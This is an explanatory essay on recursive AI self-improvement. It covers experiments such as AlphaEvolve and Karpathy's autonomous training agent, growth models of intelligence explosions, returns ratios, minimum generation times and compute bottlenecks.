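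The new scaffold mainly stopped the models from getting stuck. The smaller model had repeated itself or run out of steps so often that it finished only 55% of the test plans. With the new scaffold it finished 90%, but many of these plans were poor. On the practice tasks, the share of attempts that ended in a bad plan rose from 10% to 28%, because attempts that used to produce no plan now produced weak ones.

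The researchers then saved the best attempts made with the new scaffold and trained each model on its own. These are the average scores, out of 1, on tasks that neither the scaffold changes nor the training had used:

| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, original weights | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Smaller model, retrained | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Larger model, original weights | 0.32 | 0.44 |
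| Larger model, retrained | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For the smaller model, the gains from scaffold changes and retraining added up. The larger model gained as much from either one alone as from both together. Retraining did fix a problem that the scaffold changes had not, reducing the larger model's share of bad plans from 28% to 5% with its original scaffold. To check that the content of the training mattered, the researchers trained a copy of the larger model on the same answers in scrambled order. That copy performed much worse than it had before the training.

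This is a small version of AlphaZero's loop. The scaffold helps the model do better work than it could alone, and training then teaches the model to do that better work itself. But when Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment on web-browsing tasks, the scaffold helped and retraining added nothing. Much of the scaffold's benefit there came from showing the model its last two web pages instead of one, and training could not supply the contents of a page the model couldn't see.

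The ceiling is also less general than the paper's title suggests. Kimi K3 never received a breakdown of why the finished plans scored badly, so it had little chance of fixing them. Tian and colleagues attribute the ceiling to that missing information rather than to scaffolds in general. But when they first tried supplying it, using a different model, the results did not clearly improve.

### Faster training with the same design

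An AI can also improve the process that produces the next model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to suggest changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the models then suggest further changes to the best ones.

Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, and it found a way to make one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, and it simplified a circuit in one of the company's AI chips.

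AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helps to train the next Gemini, which creates a feedback loop. But the gain per cycle is tiny. If every cycle cut the training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 cycles. These upgrades also leave the architecture fixed, because they only make the same calculations run faster.

Ord's examples of AI improving AI include a 2026 experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy gave a coding agent the program that trains a small language model and let it run experiments unattended. The agent repeatedly changed the program, trained a model for five minutes and checked how well the model predicted text. It kept the changes that improved the predictions and undid the rest.

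In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these improvements cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model, roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Most adjusted settings, such as how quickly the weights change during training. A few affected the architecture, for example by changing how much of the preceding text some layers can use.

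Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed. But the agent ran on a large commercial model and was improving a tiny one, so its discoveries did not improve the agent itself. Five-minute tests also favour changes that produce gains quickly.

A good deal of AI progress comes from small changes like the 20 that together saved 11%. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than to rare breakthroughs like the transformer. An agent that can try hundreds of small changes is well suited to that kind of work.

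### Searching for a better architecture

Computers have been searching for better network designs since well before language models could write code. In 2021, Google researchers published Primer, a design found by a search that made random changes to the transformer, trained each variant briefly and kept the best. Two simple changes accounted for most of the improvement. At the largest size tested, about two billion weights, Primer needed a third as much compute as the original transformer to reach the same quality.

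The search that found Primer used trial and error and didn't depend on understanding why the changes worked, so an AI that can't read its own weights could still find a better architecture the same way.

Language models can now suggest design changes instead of leaving them to chance. In 2025, researchers in China reported that a system called ASI-Arch had run 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of chip time. Its models read earlier research, proposed designs, wrote the code and analysed the results. The system found 106 designs that beat the human-made ones it started from.

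All of these designs belonged to one family, meant to process long texts with less computation than a standard transformer. The margins were small, and the models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. This is good evidence that an AI can carry out architectural research, but not that it can find a design as important as the transformer. People discovered the transformer, and nobody can predict when a similar discovery will come.

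### Design, knowledge and cooperation

The three routes to recursive self-improvement in *From AGI to ASI* each have a parallel in human history:

- **Better designs.** For people, this is genetic evolution. For an AI, it includes new architectures, training methods and chips. The design determines what a mind could become if it had ideal data to learn from.
- **Accumulated knowledge.** For people, this is culture, including books, tools and teaching. An AI can store notes, proofs and programs for later use, and can learn from records of good work during training. AlphaZero improved entirely by this route.
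- **Cooperation.** When people specialise, they free up time and resources, which allow more people to specialise. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days hunting for food, however many physics books he owned.

Cooperation is the least certain of these for AI. Most groups of AI agents today are copies of the same general model with different instructions, and they save time by working in parallel rather than by specialising. Specialisation might help AIs less than it helps people, because one model can already hold the knowledge of many professions. Even so, an AI manager could talk to every worker directly, which would remove much of the cost of running a large organisation.

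People got from stone tools to spacecraft almost entirely through knowledge and cooperation. So an AI could advance a long way without redesigning itself, and a ban on new architectures might not keep progress slow.

An AI could also use those two routes much faster than people have. Human culture took thousands of years to develop partly because people grow up slowly and forget so much, and software has neither problem.

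Other causes of delay still apply. Early farmers had to wait for the harvest to find out which seeds worked, and many scientific questions still take years to answer. Millions of AIs that shared everything they knew would also share their mistakes, unless something outside the group corrected them. The self-editing agents had quick tests for catching their mistakes, but their progress still slowed.

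Yudkowsky's contrast between brains and AI therefore leaves out part of the reason to expect rapid progress. Even with a fixed architecture, an AI could do most of what people have done, and sooner. Being able to change its architecture is an extra advantage. The architectural changes AI has found for itself so far have mostly been modest, but a better design could make the other routes more productive. If a new architecture needed half as many examples to learn something, the next model would learn more from every record earlier models had left behind.

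## Under what conditions does self-improvement speed up or die out?

Most of the self-improving systems built so far gained a lot in their early rounds and then slowed down. An intelligence explosion would do the opposite. The difference depends on how strongly an AI's ability affects the speed of its own improvement. Researchers usually study this with a short equation:

*dA/dt = kA^p*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, *dA/dt* is how fast it is rising, and *k* sets the overall pace. The growth exponent *p* determines how much a more capable AI speeds up progress. If *p* is 1, an AI that is four times as capable improves four times as fast, just as the reinvested bond earns compound interest. If *p* is 0.5, it improves only twice as fast, and if *p* is 1.5, it improves eight times as fast.

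Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year:

| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The columns use the formulas *(1 + t/2)²*, *e^t* and *1/(1 − t/2)²*. The last one has a vertical asymptote at two years, so the curve passes every finite height before then. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

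The curves differ so much because *p* determines whether successive doublings take more time, the same time or less. With *p* at 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With *p* at 0.5, the first takes ten months and each later one takes 41% longer than the last. With *p* at 1.5, the first takes seven months and each later one takes 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

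An exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast take-off. The asymptote comes after *1/(k(p − 1))* years, so with *k* at 1 and *p* at 1.01, it is a century away. After two years, *A* would be about 7.5, compared with 7.4 if *p* were exactly 1, a difference too small to notice. A small *k* also delays the asymptote, which is two hundred years away when *p* is 1.5 and *k* is 0.01.

Progress continues even when the exponent is below 1, as the earlier square-root example showed. To describe a program that stops improving after a few rounds, the equation would need an extra term that halts growth.

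### Why nobody expects infinity

No computer could have infinite capability, and Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes one will. People who use these equations expect them to stop fitting before the asymptote. Exponential growth likewise describes bacteria in a dish very well until they run out of food. A curve with an asymptote would probably fit for a shorter time, but capability could rise enormously in that time.

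The 1960 population model that Thorstad used as a warning has *p* equal to 2, so the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population does. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the model's creators fitted it to two thousand years of data and dated the singularity, when the population would become infinite, to 13 November 2026. A month before that date, the population was still finite. The model had described the past well, but it didn't account for why families might start having fewer children.

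Researchers disagree about whether an "intelligence explosion" must involve infinite capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term for equations in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) uses it for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The second definition is more useful for judging danger, because growth can be that fast without following an unusual curve. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

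### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent papers derive *p* from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. He wanted to explain how researchers produce new technology:

*dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)*

Applied to AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how much an AI developer can do with a given amount of compute. *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols describe the ways in which research gets less productive:

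- ***λ* (lambda) measures duplicated effort.** If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. But some of them will chase the same idea, and large groups are hard to coordinate. With *λ* at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%.
- ***β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.** With *β* at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth that the same team can achieve by 24%.

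With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, or 0.6 in this example, and growth slows. Jones thought technology had grown exponentially anyway because a rising population kept supplying more researchers.

Now suppose AI can do all the research as well as people can. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, or *L = CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation takes three steps:

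1. Replace *L* with *CA*, which gives *dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)*.
2. Collect the powers of *A*, which gives *dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)*.
3. Hold compute constant, so that *δC^λ* is a fixed number. This is the *k* of the original equation, and *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, *p* is 1.2. Research that slows down with a fixed human workforce speeds up once the AI it produces does the work, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last.

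Compute affects only *k*. A company that doubled its chips would make progress 52% faster in this example, but *p* would still be 1.2. By the same reasoning, Li and colleagues show that moving a constant share of the AI workforce to other jobs delays the singularity without preventing it. The shape of the curve would change only if that share kept growing as the AIs improved.

### The returns ratio

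More intuitively, when efficiency doubles, new ideas become harder to find, so keeping up the same percentage growth takes more labour, 59% more if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. But doubling efficiency also doubles the AI labour force, which is more than enough, so growth speeds up.

The returns ratio *r*, which is *λ* divided by *β*, is 1.5 in this example. In a field whose workforce grows steadily, efficiency doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. When *r* is 1, the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty.

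Both *r* and *p* pass 1 when *λ* passes *β*, but on either side of that point they can be quite different:

| *λ* | *β* | *p* | *r* | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 23% longer |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13% shorter |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 2 | 10% shorter |

The field in the bottom row has the highest returns ratio but accelerates less than the one above it. The exact relationship is *p* = 1 + *β*(*r* − 1), so a high ratio has little effect if *β* is small.

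Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent, while Li and colleagues use it for the ratio. The difference matters for how fast growth accelerates, but not for whether it does. If *β* is 0.4, an exponent of 1.2 means that each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, while a returns ratio of 1.2 means that it takes only about 5% less.

### When the exponent changes

The calculation so far treats *p* as constant. In practice, *p* may fall as the easiest parts of the work run out, in which case growth would accelerate at first and then slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a growth spurt and describes two ways it could happen.

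Self-improvement can stall if AI improves only part of a process. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only the first. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency would at most double. Progress might look explosive for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

AI has less room to improve something that is already close to its limit. If code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

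According to the paper, AI will probably give the biggest boost to work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run at lower cost, and a smaller boost to new architectures, which take many resources to test. If that is right, the first bursts of improvement will come mostly from upgrades that leave the architecture unchanged, and how far they go will depend on whether AI also becomes good at the slower work of redesigning networks.

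Other feedback loops could raise the exponent. In the example where *p* is 1.2, half comes from the help that earlier discoveries give to later ones (1 − *β*, or 0.6) and half from AI labour (*λ*, also 0.6). In the real economy, better AI also earns money that pays for chips, and it may help design those chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

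In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This result depends on the trends used in the model, but it shows that holding compute constant can make self-improvement look weaker than it is.

### Improvements come in rounds

These equations all assume that every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. But a new training method doesn't make an AI better at research until someone has used it to train a model.

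Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone placed too close to its speaker. Sound from the speaker enters the microphone and comes out louder. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise well. But many steps in AI research take months or years.

Growth can look very different when improvement comes in long steps. If *p* = 2, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the AI can instead use its gains only once a year, adding *A²* each time, *A* goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth. *A* grows extraordinarily fast but is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then and each has added a finite amount.

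A true singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that the total stays finite. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first hundred rounds take about five years and the first ten thousand about ten, but the total grows without limit, so no singularity occurs. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years.

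Ord proves that a singularity occurs when both of these conditions hold, and only then:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

An AI can't make up for failing one condition by doing better on the other. If every round of self-improvement takes at least a day, the AI can't reach a singularity, however much it gains per round. A fixed gain per round is sufficient if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

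Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. This can't happen in the simple equation, where any *p* above 1 leads to an asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. But suppose capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It rises about 310-fold in a year, yet it isn't infinite at any date. A rising growth rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a singularity is coming.

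Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the continuous equation, so that each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce. Any fixed delay removes the singularity for every value of *r*, but growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and a returns ratio of about 1.39, which they chose for illustration, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, an AI that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold half a year later.

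Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count months-long training runs as one of two main obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone. They think AI could shorten these runs by finding better algorithms, because more efficient training takes less time. This seems plausible for a while. But a developer who halves the compute needed for training can either finish in half the time or train a better model in the same time, and competition may favour the better model. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, whatever developers choose.

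### Solomonoff's example with a minimum round

Solomonoff's speed explosion shows how much a minimum generation time matters. Its doublings take two years, then one year, then six months and so on, so the AIs' speed becomes infinite at four years. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because someone has to build and test each new system. The last column shows what happens if the minimum is a year instead:

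| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 32 |

With the three-month minimum doubling time, growth follows Solomonoff's curve for 3.75 years and then becomes an ordinary exponential, with speed doubling four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. With the one-year minimum, speed doubles only once a year. People working without AI, and doubling speed every two years, would have reached eight times the starting speed after six years.

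The shortest possible round of self-improvement can matter more than whether the original equation has an asymptote. A three-month minimum still allows what most people would call a fast take-off, while a one-year minimum gives institutions much more time to respond, even though both versions start out identically.

Three months is optimistic for hardware, because factories take years to build and each generation of chips has needed more researchers and money than the last. Short rounds are more plausible for software.

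The speed doesn't have to double every time to produce a singularity. Ord describes a weaker condition worked out by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, the rounds still shorten quickly enough for a singularity. If those generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, the rounds shorten too slowly. Even in the faster case, growth would become much slower once the rounds reached a minimum length, because the percentage improvement would shrink with each generation.

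### How an explosion would run its course

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to end the most explosive period. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through these phases (he numbers them from zero):

- **Phase 0.** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1.** AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
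- **Phase 2.** The rounds can't get any shorter. If each still brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
- **Phase 3.** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the example with a three-month minimum, phase 1 ends after 3.5 years, when the first three-month round begins. The example has no phase 3 because it has no ceiling. A real explosion might also skip a phase. If a ceiling were close, capability could level off while the rounds were still getting shorter.

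Economists often describe a ceiling by subtracting a term from the equation for exponential growth, which gives *dA/dt = kA − kA²/K*, where *K* is the ceiling. If *K* is 1,000, the extra term slows growth by only 1% when *A* is 10, halves it when *A* is 500, and stops it when *A* reaches 1,000. The resulting curve is S-shaped. Someone who measured progress during the early part would have almost no chance of detecting the ceiling, let alone working out its height.

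Ord lists several possible ceilings, some much lower than others:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and it can't reliably predict chaotic systems such as the weather.
- **Resources.** A mind that could use the energy of a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one limited to a single star, but spreading that far would take a very long time.
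- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer of any kind.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may likewise fall far short of the best possible program.
- **Training data.** Some skills depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and an AI might have no quick way to acquire it.
- **The starting AI.** It might have a weakness that stops the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

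An intelligence explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence, although writers on the subject sometimes assume that it would reach them and produce a perfectly rational AI. Neural networks could reach the best performance their kind of algorithm allows and still be far below those limits. An AI would then need a radically new architecture to improve further. Two explosions might also end at very different levels of intelligence.

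None of these ceilings has to be near the human level. *From AGI to ASI* expects frictions to turn any real explosion into an S-curve, but says the point at which they would take effect is unknown. If the curve leveled off at ten thousand times human ability, its steep part would still feel much like an explosion to anyone living through it.

### What is *A* supposed to measure?

So far *A* has stood at different points for capability, algorithmic efficiency and computing speed. The choice matters because the same progress can follow quite different curves depending on how it is measured.

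Chess has an unusually good scale, the Elo rating, but even there it isn't clear how fast computers have improved. A difference of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player's odds of winning are ten to one. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. A sceptic could therefore cite the ratings to argue that progress is merely linear, while an enthusiast could cite the odds to argue that it is exponential.

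Researchers don't agree on what to measure for general intelligence. Most tests count how many tasks an AI can do. Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, so if two systems end up equally good at a skill, the one that needed less data or compute to learn it is more intelligent. Researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give different abilities, such as mathematics and judging people.

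In the growth equation, changing the scale used to measure *A* changes *p*. If *A* grows exponentially, *p* is 1, but the logarithm of *A* grows linearly, so on that scale *p* is 0. A claim that self-improvement is "faster than exponential" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale. Ord shows that singularities are more robust to such changes, since if *A* goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

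This breaks down when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of its working hours, so that it works for ten hours between mistakes on average. If the error rate falls to 1%, the average rises to a hundred hours, at 0.1% to a thousand, and at zero it becomes infinite. The average can become infinite without anything impossible happening, because the AI's reliability has only risen from 90% to 100%.

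One of the best-known measures of AI progress is the time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR, which is roughly how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person. Ord argues that this could rise to infinity if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The AI might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas. A steep rise is good evidence of progress on that work, but it wouldn't by itself show that an intelligence explosion was under way.

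### More labour or smarter labour

The derivation of *p* from Jones's model uses efficiency, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each researcher is only as clever as before. Ord says "labour explosion" is a more precise term for the result than "intelligence explosion".

He regards the model as something of a lower bound because AIs could also spend time making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more. This is reasonable if the AIs can already do every part of the research. If they lack a necessary skill, such as choosing which questions are worth asking, running a million more of them may not supply it. And if copies share the same blind spots, a large workforce will duplicate a lot of effort, which means a lower *λ* and *p*.

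Greater efficiency may also raise ability less than it seems to. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. Ability would also grow tenfold a year if it is proportional to effective compute, but it would rise by only one step a year if each equal step needs ten times as much effective compute as the last. The paper treats both outcomes, and anything in between, as possible.

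Self-improvement could also speed up in some skills but not others. To keep improving itself, an AI needs to be good at finding better algorithms, but not at running a hospital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this kind of narrow acceleration as more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve quickly at algorithms, mathematics and programming because results there are easy to check, and more slowly at work that is harder to judge.

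### How soon could anyone tell?

Even with a perfect measure, an explosion could be hard to recognise early. Li and colleagues model an idealised observer who sees each improvement as it happens and knows how fast improvements were arriving at the start. She only has to decide whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating at one particular rate. They use a returns ratio of about 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about four and a half months. Without randomness, the singularity would come after nearly 17 months.

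Her chances depend on how progress is divided up:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements she must see to keep her chance of error to 5% | Average time that takes | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

She can recognise the acceleration with more than half the time remaining if progress consists of many small improvements, but only near the end if it consists of a few large ones. Large improvements also make the date of the singularity much harder to predict. With improvements of 1%, chance alone moves the date by little more than a month either way, but with doublings the singularity could plausibly come anywhere from 10 to 32 months after the start.

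These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model leaves out compute limits, training delays and ceilings. A real observer would have worse data but might learn other useful things, such as how long each training run took. For this reason, Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. A falling generation time would be a warning even if people disagreed about how to measure intelligence.

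## Do diminishing returns and scarce computing power hold the process back?

Self-improvement could stall because good ideas get harder to find, or because AI researchers don't have enough chips to test the ideas they have. Economists have used the past decade of AI research to estimate how serious each problem is. Their estimates are rough, and those for the chip shortage contradict each other.

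### How fast AI software has improved

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to match an old result. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet set a record for recognising objects in photographs. According to estimates in *From AGI to ASI*, the compute needed to match AlexNet has since fallen about threefold every year. The efficiency of language models has improved at a similar rate or faster, up to sixfold a year by one recent estimate. The computing power that chips deliver per dollar has grown only about 1.5-fold a year.

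*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that matching GPT-2 took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year. It also cites a much higher figure, tenfold a year, from *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The figures differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while others cover every stage.

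AI developers achieved these rates with rapidly growing resources. The compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the same decade, so we can't infer directly from this record how fast software would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### How much of the progress depended on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why training language models had become, by an earlier estimate, 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same quality.

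Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gave a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the researchers measured only 7.9 times when they tested all the changes at once. Even with generous allowances for things they could not test, such as better training data, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Before the transformer, the leading design for language was a network called an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of quality, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the compute that leading models used in 2023 gives the following picture:

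| Source of the gain | Gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All of them together | About 3,360-fold |

The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, if every doubling counts equally. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), attributed only about a fifth of the progress to the transformer.

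The exact numbers deserve some caution, because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights and the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond that. The general finding is more secure, and it means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. If a company kept training the same transformer design on ever more compute, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

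If the benefits of better algorithms depend on scale, an AI that improves its software on a fixed set of chips will gain less than the historical rates suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising quality above 100 has no further effect without more chips.

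The same paper replies that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that need less compute, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

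Fully automated research can speed up only if the returns ratio *r* is above 1, meaning that efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* in two ways for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

One method compares growth in a field's efficiency with growth in the number of papers published. The other uses data on OpenAI's staff and compute from late 2022 onwards. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, while compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two-thirds of spending. With that weighting, research effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts *r* just below 1.

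*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a similar method with rounder numbers. Efficiency, staff and experimental compute each tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The table sets these estimates side by side, with the ranges that GovAI reports for the ones based on papers:

| What the estimate covers | Measure of research effort | Central value of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
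| Computer vision and reinforcement learning | Papers | 1.2 or more | 0.4 to 2.7 across the two fields |
| OpenAI (Ho and Whitfill) | Staff and compute | Just below 1 | None given |
| Leading AI companies (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) | Staff and compute | About 1 | None given |

So the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold above which progress would accelerate. Researchers agree more about the case without AI labour. Eth and Davidson, among others, find that progress in AI software would not accelerate by itself with a fixed human workforce.

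GovAI calculates how fast progress would be if the estimates based on papers were right. Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. If the first doubling of efficiency took 4.5 months and nothing else slowed progress, each later doubling would take 24% less time than the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

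That calculation depends heavily on the estimate of *λ*, which is suspect. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which implies that they help one another far more than they get in one another's way. If *λ* were 0.5 instead, and *β* were low enough to keep *r* at 1.39, each doubling would take only 9% less time than the last, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about 44 months. Even a perfect estimate of *r* would therefore leave the speed of a take-off highly uncertain.

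### Why the past is a poor guide to *r*

Nobody has a good count of the people whose work improved language models. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the "residual connections" in transformers, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, owe a great deal to computer vision research. If we count OpenAI's staff instead, we leave out the university researchers whose work the company builds on. If university research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, total research effort also grew more slowly than OpenAI's staff, and the real *r* is higher than the estimate.

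Growing compute creates an error in the opposite direction. Chips and research effort increased together, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may have come from larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues' results give some empirical support for this concern. However, most estimates cover only the first stage of training. Including later improvements, such as teaching models to reason at length or giving them better scaffolds, would make *r* higher.

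Jones's model may also fail in an intelligence explosion, which would multiply the amount of research many times over. Economists tested the model on economies in which research grew by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it allows unlimited progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers. But Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

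### What happens when thinking is cheap and chips are not

An AI that thinks of a new training method still has to test it, usually by training a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024, and the other 90% on experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

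Automation would make thinking far more plentiful. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands. But two million researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), to describe how well one input can replace another. When *σ* is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At zero, labour and compute are like left and right shoes, and extra labour is useless without extra compute.

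If labour *L* and experimental compute *K* have equal weights, research output is

*F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*.

If *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and the formula simplifies to *F = 2/(1/K + 1/L)*. When *K* and *L* are both 1, output is 1. If AI labour then grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, *1/L* approaches zero and research output approaches 2, only double its starting level.

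Small changes in *σ* make a huge difference to this limit. Here is the research output for several values, with compute always fixed at 1:

| Labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.83 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers a case like the one in the third column, in which an unlimited supply of "God-like AIs" would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That limit is firm, but thirty years of progress in one year would still be a very fast take-off while it lasted.

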